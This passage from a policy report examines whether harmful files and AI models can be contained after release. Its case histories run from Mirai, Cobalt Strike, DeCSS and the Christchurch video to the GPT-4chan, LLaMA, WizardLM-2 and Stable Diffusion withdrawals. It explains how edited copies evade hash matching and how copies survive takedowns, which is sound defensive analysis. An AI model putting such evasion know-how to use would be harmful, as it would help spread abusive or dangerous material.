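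Mirai's publication increased the number of operators much more than the number of infected devices. Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, before the release. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February. Every operator relied on the same set of badly secured devices, and each copy of Mirai shut down competing programs on any device it infected. The November peak came when one variant gained an exploit for home routers, which let it infect a new set of devices.

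### What device fixes and arrests achieved

Deutsche Telekom, whose customers' routers had come under attack in November, could update those routers automatically and did so quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains the fall from the peak. They also found that infections had fallen since September by 98.5 percent at Telefónica Colombia, 90 percent at the Vietnamese company VNPT and 80 percent at Claro in Brazil. These three networks accounted for about 30 percent of the total decrease, and the researchers suspect that some operators had taken action. If they are right, a few companies removed tens of thousands of infections without having to persuade each camera owner to change a password.

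Arrests came too late to explain much of this decline. On 23 February 2017, five days before the researchers' measurements ended, police arrested the man suspected of the Deutsche Telekom attack. An arrest can stop one operator, but other people still have the code. SecurityWeek reported that variants were still multiplying after police had caught Mirai's developer. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) counted 13,281 pieces of malicious software for internet-connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018. Mirai made up about 3 percent of the 2016 total and between a third and a half in the following two years. Such counts treat every slightly altered copy as a new item, so they are better evidence that people kept reusing the code than that more devices were under attack.

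Publishing Mirai's source code also helped defenders. Antonakakis and colleagues used it to work out how to recognise Mirai's traffic, which made it possible for them to count infected devices. Open weights offer researchers a similar benefit.

### Cobalt Strike and the hunt for servers

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security professionals use to imitate an attack on a client's network. Criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s. The UK's National Crime Agency says criminals need little skill or money to use the program because it comes with training guides and videos. In 2021, attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80 percent of its computer system. Microsoft estimates that criminals tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with pirated copies over two years. TechTarget reports that by 2023 Microsoft had linked ransomware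 families that relied on pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Nobody could delete the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from criminals' computers, but investigators could target the servers used in attacks. When a victim opens a malicious attachment, the program installs a component called a Beacon, which contacts a server for the attacker's instructions. Investigators can find the server and ask the company that hosts it to shut it down. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra (the owner of Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare companies share information about threats, announced a court order that let them seize web domains used in these attacks, according to SANS Institute's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). In earlier operations Microsoft had targeted the control servers of one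 family of malicious software at a time. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* says the new campaign targeted pirated copies of the tool itself, worldwide.

Police forces joined the effort in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency and its partners identified 690 pirated installations of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week they had taken down 593 of them, or 86 percent, by seizing servers and notifying providers. That figure does not show how many criminals set up new servers the following week. Europol, the European police agency, promised similar action for as long as criminals kept abusing older versions, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*.

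Fortra claimed a much larger success in March 2025, when its *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra also reported that its partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that the average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits the faster takedowns largely to automated notices to hosting providers.

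Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it has an interest in showing that the misuse is under control. It published the 80% figure without the underlying counts or an explanation of how it counted, and The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* attributes the figure to the company alone. A fall in the number of copies seen in use could also mean that criminals had learned to hide their servers or had moved to another tool, in which case victims would be no safer. The campaign probably made pirated copies harder to use, since each server now lasted only a week or two, but it is unknown whether the number of successful attacks fell as a result.

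### How far the comparison with AI models holds

An exploit stops working against a computer once the flaw it uses is patched. The patch for EternalBlue has been available since March 2017, and computers that have installed it are safe from the exploit no matter how many people have the code. A model that can find software flaws remains useful to an attacker after defenders patch one of them, because the attacker can use it to look for another.

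Suppose a conscientious organisation has a 95 percent chance of installing any given patch before attackers use the flaw. Its chance of being exposed to a single exploit is then 5 percent. If a model finds 50 flaws in its software, the chance that at least one is still open rises to 92 percent, assuming each patch succeeds or fails independently. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because organisations with automatic updates install nearly every patch in time and those without them miss many. Defenders can also use a capable model to find and repair flaws before attackers do, which is the aim of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders.

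Some defences in these cases did not depend on knowing the flaw. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet, would have protected NHS organisations from WannaCry whether or not they had installed the patch. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend that household devices accept remote connections only from the local network or from particular providers. Such measures close off a route into the system, so they also work against undiscovered flaws. This lesson applies to AI models better than the others from these cases, though an attacker can still get in another way, such as by sending a convincing e-mail.

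The Cobalt Strike campaign would be harder to repeat against an AI model, because a privately run model needs no server that investigators could find. Police can still take down a server that an attacker uses to control a hacked network, but they may never learn that a model was involved, or which one. Hosting companies are more like the 129 service providers, since they can cut off a customer who misuses a model.

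The legal position also differs. Fortra and its partners were pursuing unauthorised copies of a commercial product. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, authorises the copies in advance, so a court would need another ground to act against the people who hold them.

WannaCry's domain check has no reliable counterpart in an open-weight model. A developer could ship the model with software that contacts a server before each use and blocks the model from running if the server returns a stop signal. But anyone with the weights could run the model without that software.

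Mirai is the closest of the three precedents to a model with public weights, because people could freely copy and alter it. But Mirai could reach a new kind of device only when a person added a new password or exploit. A sufficiently capable model could help its user find the next exploit, so the pool of possible targets would grow sooner.

All three cases concern break-ins to computers, where defenders can repair the target. Files that people spread for their content, such as banned books and films, are closer precedents for a model whose harm comes from the images it makes.

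## Case histories of files that authorities tried to ban

Sometimes the content of the file is the problem, so defenders have no flaw to patch. Film companies tried to suppress a program that unlocked DVDs and later a number that unlocked high-definition discs. The US State Department ordered the plans for a printable gun removed from the web. Facebook and other platforms tried to block a video of a mass murder.

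### DeCSS

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which only licensed players could decode. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) describes how that protection failed. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the decryption keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that copies a film from a DVD to a computer. He was apparently trying to make DVDs play on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. By the end of the year hundreds of websites were posting the program.

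The industry sent letters demanding that websites remove DeCSS, but many refused, according to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The industry then sued in two states. In California, an industry association sued every operator it could identify and told the court that at least 118 websites in 11 US states and 11 countries had displayed DeCSS or linked to it, according to Quimbee's case summary, *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner*.

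Eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers. On 20 January 2000 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered him to stop posting DeCSS. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that he complied but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it. The district court's final order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) therefore also barred him from knowingly linking to copies in order to spread them.

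The lawsuits over DeCSS helped people find the program. Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a web page about the case, noted that the industry's court filings listed many of the sites that carried it. People also printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a haiku, according to USENIX's *Other DeCSS Issues*.

It is less clear that the lawsuits increased the number of copies. Hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS before the New York case began, and the trial produced no reliable count. Gold, a lawyer for the studios, objected that the defence had shown only that a search for "DeCSS" returned a few hundred results, and a page can mention a program without offering it. The case is good evidence that an order against one publisher leaves the other copies in place, but not that it makes a file spread faster.

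The copies also weakened one of the industry's legal arguments. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against another website operator, Andrew Bunner, because "untold numbers" of people had downloaded DeCSS before the lawsuit and it might no longer have been a trade secret (Fineman, 2004, *Cases of Note*). The New York order survived because it relied on a law against distributing tools that break copy protection, whether or not they are secret. Trade secret law would not help against an open-weight model either, since the developer published the weights deliberately.

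### The AACS key

HD-DVD, a later disc format, used a different form of encryption called AACS. A hacker broke it in December 2006, and one of its keys, a short number, was soon on the web. *HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play* (Windley, 2007) discussed the key on 13 February, when it was already several weeks old. The body that licensed AACS responded by issuing new keys, and in April it also asked Google to remove blog posts that contained the old one. According to a news report quoted by the blogger russabbott (2007), hardly anyone noticed these efforts until the body's letters reached Digg, a website where users submitted and voted on links.

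Digg, a company with 25 employees, removed links to the AACS key on its lawyers' advice. The Register (2007) reported that many users considered this censorship and kept reposting the links. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* describes how, for a while, Digg's whole front page consisted of links to the key. Digg gave in that night, and its founder posted the key himself. On 2 May Google listed 36,000 pages containing the key, most only a few days old, according to Boing Boing's *Digg users revolt over AACS key* (2007). A YouTube video of a musician singing the key got more than 45,000 plays.

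This is better evidence of a backlash than the DeCSS case because the key had been public for months and attracted wide attention only after the letters and Digg's removals. But most of the new copies were protests, and someone who posts a number in protest may never use it to copy a film, so copies of the key probably increased much more than piracy did.

### The Liberator files

On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published the files for a 3D-printed handgun called the Liberator. Three days later the State Department demanded that he take them down, along with the files for nine other firearm components, because publishing them might break arms export rules. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* reports more than 100,000 downloads in the first two days, a figure that comes from the group itself.

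Wilson removed the files from his own site. The letter asked for their removal from all public access, which he said "might be an impossible standard", Motherboard reported. Copies remained on Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and on The Pirate Bay, according to Popular Science (2013). The files were also circulating over BitTorrent, according to Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central website has to store it.

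The first 100,000 downloads of the gun files came before the State Department's letter, so the letter can't have caused them and was too late to prevent them. A popular AI model can spread just as fast. At 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b reaches 100,000 in a day. After downloading, the user still needs a 3D printer to make the gun or powerful processors to run a large model.

### The Christchurch video

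On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), reports that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. By then a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours, according to its statement *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, or about four in five, during upload, before anyone could watch them. Its success rate over all copies was lower, because these figures exclude the copies it missed.

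### How hash matching works

Facebook recognised copies mainly by hash matching. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Technology companies share hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A member company finds a terrorist video on its platform and computes the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, so sharing the hash does not spread the video.
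2. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the company adds the hash to a shared database.
3. When a user uploads a file to another member's platform, that platform computes the file's hash and looks for it in the database.
4. If the hashes match, a person reviews the file, and the platform decides what to do under its own rules.

The simplest kind of hash matches only exact copies. If someone changes one pixel or trims one second, the altered file has a completely different hash and goes undetected.

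Platforms therefore also use hashes that change only slightly when the picture does. In a basic version, a program shrinks a video frame to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Slight blurring might change three of the 64 values, while an unrelated video would typically differ in about 32. A platform could then treat any file with up to ten differences as a match. But if someone films the video from a television at an angle, the picture shifts across the grid and perhaps 20 values change. Raising the limit to 20 would catch that copy but also flag more unrelated videos.

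Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. Some people kept editing it to defeat detection. Many others changed it unintentionally by filming a screen, and websites cut it into new formats to attract visitors. Facebook responded by also matching the soundtrack, which often stays intact when the picture changes. It used GIFCT's database to share the versions it had found. Rosen also suspected that news reports about the video had led people to look for it and share it, which would be an example of the attention hazard, but he gave no measurement of this effect.

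GIFCT then created a crisis protocol modeled on the response to Christchurch. When an attacker's footage starts to spread, GIFCT's board can activate the protocol, which alerts member companies and governments and lets members share hashes of the footage under a common label. By the end of 2025, members had shared hashes for 13 attacks. The whole database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six versions of each. The Christchurch label alone covered 90,772 hashes. These totals don't measure how many fewer people saw the footage because members shared hashes.

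### Copies that survived

Facebook had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, but after a year Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found eight versions of the video on the site. One was sped up, another was in black and white, and some had added music. Two carried a warning about violent content, so Facebook had apparently recognised them as violent but not as the banned video.

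In *Digital Threat Report*, Squire used commercial matching software to search more than 20 mainstream platforms for videos of the Christchurch attack and two later ones. The software found 12,246 copies of the Christchurch video from the day of the attack, 43 percent of them on Twitter. Five years later, Squire could still find dozens of copies of the three videos. Vimeo removed all 16 Christchurch copies she reported, each within days. X (formerly Twitter) took 17 days to reply that the 13 videos in her sample broke no rules. It removed 12 of them only after her organisation asked for comment.

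Blocking works only while a platform keeps it running. The Spinoff's *Alarm at Twitter inaction over videos of Christchurch mosque terrorist attacks* reports that Twitter had promised to prevent uploads of the video. After Elon Musk bought the company, a clip got more than 150,000 views in two days before Twitter removed it. Crikey took this as a sign that the earlier blocking had stopped. Twitter, by then renamed X, left GIFCT in 2025. The British organisation Tell MAMA found that a neo-Nazi account on X had posted footage of the attack, edited to look like a video game, in both 2025 and 2026.

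Squire's search did not cover smaller sites that remove very little. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 had watched a clip of the Christchurch shooting on one of them, 4chan, and named that shooting as his inspiration, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Christchurch Livestream Video Found On Twitter*. The large platforms probably kept a great many people from seeing the video by chance, but they did not prevent a future murderer from watching it on a laxer site.

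### Did quiet blocking make the difference?

The Digg revolt and the Christchurch response seem to show that public legal demands multiply copies, while quiet technical blocking reduces exposure. This is plausible because a legal letter gives people something to protest against, whereas a failed upload usually attracts no attention. But people also regarded the two files differently. Digg's users thought the key was harmless and its removal unjust, while few people would defend the right to post a murder video. And although the blocking was quiet, the Christchurch video was already world news.

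The Liberator case fits the rule less well, because there is no count of downloads after the State Department's letter to compare with the first 100,000. These cases are also famous, and a successful attempt at suppression would probably never have become famous. Only statistical studies of many removals can show how often they backfire.

### What carries over to AI models

A model file is much harder to repost in protest than a number or a short program. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, gpt-oss-120b takes about an hour and a half to transfer and GLM-5.2 about 34 hours. Few websites will store a terabyte for a stranger. BitTorrent can handle files of this size, but someone has to keep a complete copy online, and downloaders need to know where to look. If the few large hubs blocked a very large model, it could become much harder to find. A model small enough to fit on a laptop would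 be easier to repost.

Depending on a few hubs also has a drawback, because one that refuses to cooperate can undo much of the others' work, as Twitter did with the Christchurch video. Hubs operate under different governments, as file hosts do. Mega was in New Zealand when the State Department wrote to Wilson. No model hub is on GIFCT's list of companies that use its database, so hubs would have to join GIFCT or build their own database.

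Exact hashes would let hubs recognise an unchanged model uploaded under a new name, with almost no false alarms, but they would miss most derivatives. People routinely convert models to other formats or store the weights with less precision so they fit on smaller machines, and either change produces a new hash. A hub could instead compare the weights themselves, since light modification usually changes them little. But a version adapted to a neglected language might match the original as closely as one with its restrictions removed. An altered copy of the Christchurch video still shows the murders, whereas a hub may have to test a derivative model to learn whether it is dangerous.

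Many people have legitimate uses for a capable model. Hugging Face's security team, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Removing such a model could anger people with the skills and hardware to share it elsewhere, much as Digg's removals angered its users. An image model trained on child sexual abuse material would have far fewer defenders, so hubs could expect more cooperation. Even a filter that blocks only exact copies would be useful against a file that contains malicious code, because the people who download it don't want the code and have no reason to repost it.

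The Christchurch video caused harm when people watched it, often on the platform that was trying to block it, whereas a model causes harm after someone downloads it, on a machine that the hub cannot monitor. The DeCSS filings suggest that authorities should privately send hubs the list of pages to remove, because a public list would also show attackers where to find the remaining copies.

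## Case reports of AI models withdrawn after release, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, developers and hubs withdrew three AI models and one training dataset after release, and Meta tried to contain a fourth model that had leaked. These cases resemble a dangerous open-weight model more closely than computer worms or murder videos do, because most of the files were hosted on the same hubs that distribute models today. Public records also show who found the problem, who decided how to respond, how long that took, what the public heard and which copies survived.

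### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, trained the freely available language model GPT-J on millions of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist and extremist content. He ran the resulting model, GPT-4chan, as a bot on the same board without telling users it was a bot, and it posted more than 30,000 messages. In early June he put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

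Other researchers objected on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer could understand training and testing such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Removing the model could not undo the posting. A doctor who does safety research objected that anyone could download the model freely, a problem that removal could address. Medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and the doctor proposed a similar system for GPT-4chan.

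Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. The replies described a risk but gave no such example. One commenter argued that GPT-4chan was unusually prone to abusive language and that someone who downloaded it could produce abuse automatically and in bulk, as Kilcher's bot had done.

Hugging Face changed its position several times. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in the discussion that after a long internal debate, the staff had at first decided to keep the model. Kilcher's description warned about the model's problems, and the company had disabled the box that let visitors try it on the page. Delangue also saw some research value in the model because it had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, which suggested a weakness in the test. But disabling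 the box did little about the larger risk, since anyone who wanted to flood a forum would download the model anyway. Another commenter said it had already been downloaded more than 1,000 times and urged the company to remove the weights. Hugging Face hurriedly released a gating feature, which puts conditions on access to a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan.

Hugging Face then blocked downloads altogether, apparently within about a week of the release. In the discussion *Conditions for availability*, a staff member explained that the company had wanted to agree on changes with Kilcher but had run out of time. It then weighed open research against the spread of racist, sexist and similar content, and decided that the spread of such content was the greater concern. Kilcher offered to accept any conditions the company chose, but it made the block indefinite because it could find no licence or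 gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

In the same discussion, Hugging Face acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait. A delay then would have kept the model from everyone, but Hugging Face blocked it only after more than 1,000 downloads.

Users had already copied GPT-4chan's files to other sites before the model was removed. One participant posted the files' hashes so that downloaders could check that they had the genuine model. A Californian company announced that it would back up other models that hubs might consider inappropriate, so this removal may have made later removals harder. More than two years afterwards, the documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, still directed users to surviving copies of GPT-4chan.

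### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of LLaMA, a language model in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved individually. The licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta did not intend to make the weights public. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and on Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

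Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy for sharing models still balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). At the same time, Meta began sending takedown requests, and Delangue cautioned Hugging Face's users against uploading the weights.

One of these requests was a copyright notice that covered 403 projects on GitHub, although Meta needed to name only one. On 20 March 2023, a contractor for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against llama-dl, a project that Meta accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. GitHub users can copy a project with one click, and many had copied this one. There were more than 100 copies, and the notice alleged that most of them also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network.

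This procedure has limits. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who believes a removal was a mistake can contest it, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Meta might have lost such a case, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers that a computer program sets during training. No website owner could act on a notice about the BitTorrent copies, which had been circulating for more than two weeks by the date of the GitHub notice.

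On 6 June, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers had received the weights, what takedown notices it had sent and whether it had tracked misuse (U.S. Senate, 2023). They gave Meta nine days to answer. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, but argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the consequences.

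The senators had thin evidence of danger, and they wrote that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen". They noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. They also noted that people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers.

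Experts who spoke to VentureBeat considered the letter a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The senators' questions came too late to affect the leaked copies, but some concerned the next release, such as whether Meta had rules for keeping a very capable model private or could let researchers use one on Meta's servers. After the leak and the letter, Meta still published the weights of later Llama models for general download.

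### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers in China released WizardLM-2, built on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and deleted it within hours. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally missed toxicity testing and would release the model again after completing the test. According to a news report relayed by Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication. An employee said the board's tests check whether a model will do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content.

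Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority found that even the team's chat server appeared to contain a link to a list of copies. News of the deletion came too late to explain the original downloads, but it may have encouraged people to share their copies. Microsoft had also advertised WizardLM-2 as one of the most powerful open models, which was reason enough to share it. There is no count of downloads that would separate the two motives.

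The hosting company OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 online almost immediately and continued to offer it after Microsoft withdrew it, with the label "experimental". OctoAI also ran its own toxicity test. Such a test can be useful when the developer has not finished one, but a company that sells access to a model has a financial interest in the model passing.

Microsoft's clean-up also affected people with no connection to WizardLM-2, because the team's older models and datasets disappeared from public view on Hugging Face. Users had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month in total, and some demonstrations that relied on them were due to stop working.

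### LAION-5B

Problems with training data are harder to notice than a bot's insults or a missed test. LAION-5B, compiled by the non-profit LAION, is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including the Stable Diffusion models. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the Stanford Internet Observatory checked the list for child sexual abuse material. Without looking at the images, the researchers compared image hashes with those of known abuse images and used AI classifiers to find further candidates, which child-protection organisations then checked. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

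LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) described the removal as a temporary precaution. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law requires holders to delete such material immediately. It urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links, but had no way to check whether they did.

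LAION later complained that it had learned of the finding from Bloomberg journalists and not from Stanford, which it said had known for weeks or even months. In software security, whoever found the problem would normally have told LAION first. LAION acted the day it heard, so earlier notice might have taken the list offline sooner. But public chat messages show that LAION's leaders already knew such material might have entered the dataset, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

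Stanford had meanwhile reported the images' addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Reporting the addresses could also protect against surviving copies of LAION-5B, because the dataset contains links. Once a website removes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy, including those whose owners ignored LAION's request. Reporting cannot help with images that someone has already downloaded, or with a model that has already learned from them.

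### How LAION cleaned the dataset

On 30 August 2024, just over eight months after the withdrawal, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed hashes for its whole dataset in 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed.

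LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the links that led to known abuse material, because many of them were probably dead. It used this figure to reject claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. But hash lists contain only images that child-protection organisations have already found, so the true number could be higher if the dataset also linked to undiscovered abuse images.

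Publishing a cleaned dataset created an attention hazard, because anyone with the old version could compare the two, as attackers do with patched software, to get a list of suspected abuse images. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from the less strict of its two new versions, so the 2,236 links make up only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries. People with old copies can clean their own data by deleting all the missing entries, without learning which links were illegal.

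Deleting the extra entries removed only about 1 percent of the dataset. A developer cannot delete the influence of a few images from a trained model in the same way, because that influence is spread across the model's weights.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

For this reason Thiel also advised that developers retire image generators already trained on LAION-5B and that distribution stop "where feasible", as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes the report. His main concern was an early version of Stable Diffusion with few filters, which Stanford called the most popular model for making explicit images. In an Associated Press article published in Fortune (2023), he urged legitimate platforms to stop offering it, especially versions people often used to generate abusive images. He criticised Civitai, a hub favoured by people who make AI-generated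 pornography, for lacking safeguards against images of children.

The company Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Runway's page on Hugging Face stayed up for more than eight months after Thiel's advice. The company removed it on 29 August 2024, as The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) confirms. LAION released its cleaned dataset the next day.

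Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code", meaning that it was retiring material it no longer maintained, and did not mention child abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available. The removal also came a day after French prosecutors charged the founder of the messaging app Telegram, partly over the alleged distribution of child abuse images. Harris thought the founder's arrest showed that founders could become personally liable for what their platforms carry. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway could also have retired the two-year-old model because it was out of date.

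Runway's explanation gave users little reason to stop using the model. Many programs downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page and failed when the page disappeared. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, a user of one such program, advised others to use another copy. A clearer explanation might have persuaded some users to switch to a different model, though it would also have drawn attention to what this one could produce.

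Copies of the model remained on Hugging Face itself, at other addresses, after Runway's page was removed. Two re-uploads, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describe themselves as a mirror and an archive of that page, and both were still online in the summer of 2026.

### Written rules and decisions made on the day

GitHub acted on Meta's LLaMA notice under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which explains how it applies the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law on how websites should handle copyright complaints. GitHub did not have to decide whether LLaMA was dangerous. Its public record of the notice is dated the day after Meta sent it.

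Microsoft also had a written rule requiring safety approval before publication. The WizardLM-2 team had broken it, so Microsoft could delete the model without making a new judgement about how harmful it was. But an approval rule mainly helps before release. Microsoft could have enforced it by preventing researchers from publishing until the board had signed off, and then it would not have needed to track down copies.

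Hugging Face had no settled procedure for a model like GPT-4chan. It debated the case internally and with its users, built the gate during the dispute and then abandoned it. Delangue acknowledged that the company was "still just scratching the surface" of ethics reviews. The company was more familiar with ownership disputes. When someone asked for Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 page to be removed over intellectual property, the company labelled the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, as the discussion *Legal issue(s)* shows.

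Terms of service did not guarantee consistent decisions. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. In one case, a co-founder cited the company's rule against impersonating people without consent. But similar models of President Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

LAION acted on the day it learned of the problem and cited the law in support. It later cleaned the dataset more systematically, using hash lists from expert organisations and publishing the results for each list. Runway's short statement used the word "planned", which implies an earlier decision, but it does not show when the company made that decision or whether it was following a rule.

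### How little of the evidence concerned dangerous capabilities

Of the four models, only Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a well-documented ability to cause grave harm. Stanford and the child-safety group Thorn had found that open-source image generators could produce realistic abuse images, and Thiel counted Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the "tainted" models that still could. It is less clear how much the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to this ability, since they were a tiny share of the data. Retraining the model without them might therefore not remove the ability.

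The evidence about the other models was weaker. Kilcher had shown that GPT-4chan could flood a forum with abuse, but not that it could do anything that models already available could not. LLaMA's critics feared spam, fraud and malicious software, mostly based on what such a model might do. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because testing was incomplete, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the model was dangerous. LAION-5B is a dataset, and the problem was its illegal content.

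None of the developers publicly withdrew a model because tests had shown that it could help someone carry out a serious attack. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer, a hub or a determined attacker would behave if a model could be used to break into hospitals or make a weapon. They are better evidence about copying, since people also copy models that are not dangerous. Copies survived whether the owner acted within hours, as Microsoft did, or after eight months, as Runway did. The withdrawals may still have reduced casual use, but nobody measured how many people gave up looking after each removal.

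| Case | Who found the problem | Who acted, and how quickly | Public explanation | Basis for the decision | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Researchers and other Hugging Face users | Hugging Face; gated and then blocked downloads, apparently within about a week | Racist, sexist and similar content outweighed research value; no way to limit use to research | Made on the day | Torrents and copies on other sites |
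| LLaMA, March 2023 | Leak became public on 4chan | Meta; takedown requests within days, notice against llama-dl after more than two weeks | Unauthorised copying | Written copyright procedure | BitTorrent copies |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The developer | Microsoft's researchers; within hours of release | Missed toxicity test | Written approval rule | Re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face; a hosted version at OctoAI |
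| LAION-5B, December 2023 | Stanford Internet Observatory | LAION; on the day it learned of the finding, with a cleaned version eight months later | Caution over suspected child abuse images | Made on the day, with reference to data protection law | Older copies held by users; models trained on the data |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Stanford Internet Observatory | Runway; eight months after the finding | Planned retirement of unmaintained models | Unclear | Re-uploads on Hugging Face |

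## What observation of model hubs shows about removal

The withdrawals of 2022 to 2024 each involved a single model or dataset, but hubs have to decide whether to remove thousands of files, many of them derivatives whose uploaders give only a username. Because hub pages are public, journalists and researchers can count the models that remain online, look for copies of deleted ones and check whether an uploader still has an account. Most of this evidence comes from Civitai and from Hugging Face, the most widely used hub.

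### The steps open to a hub

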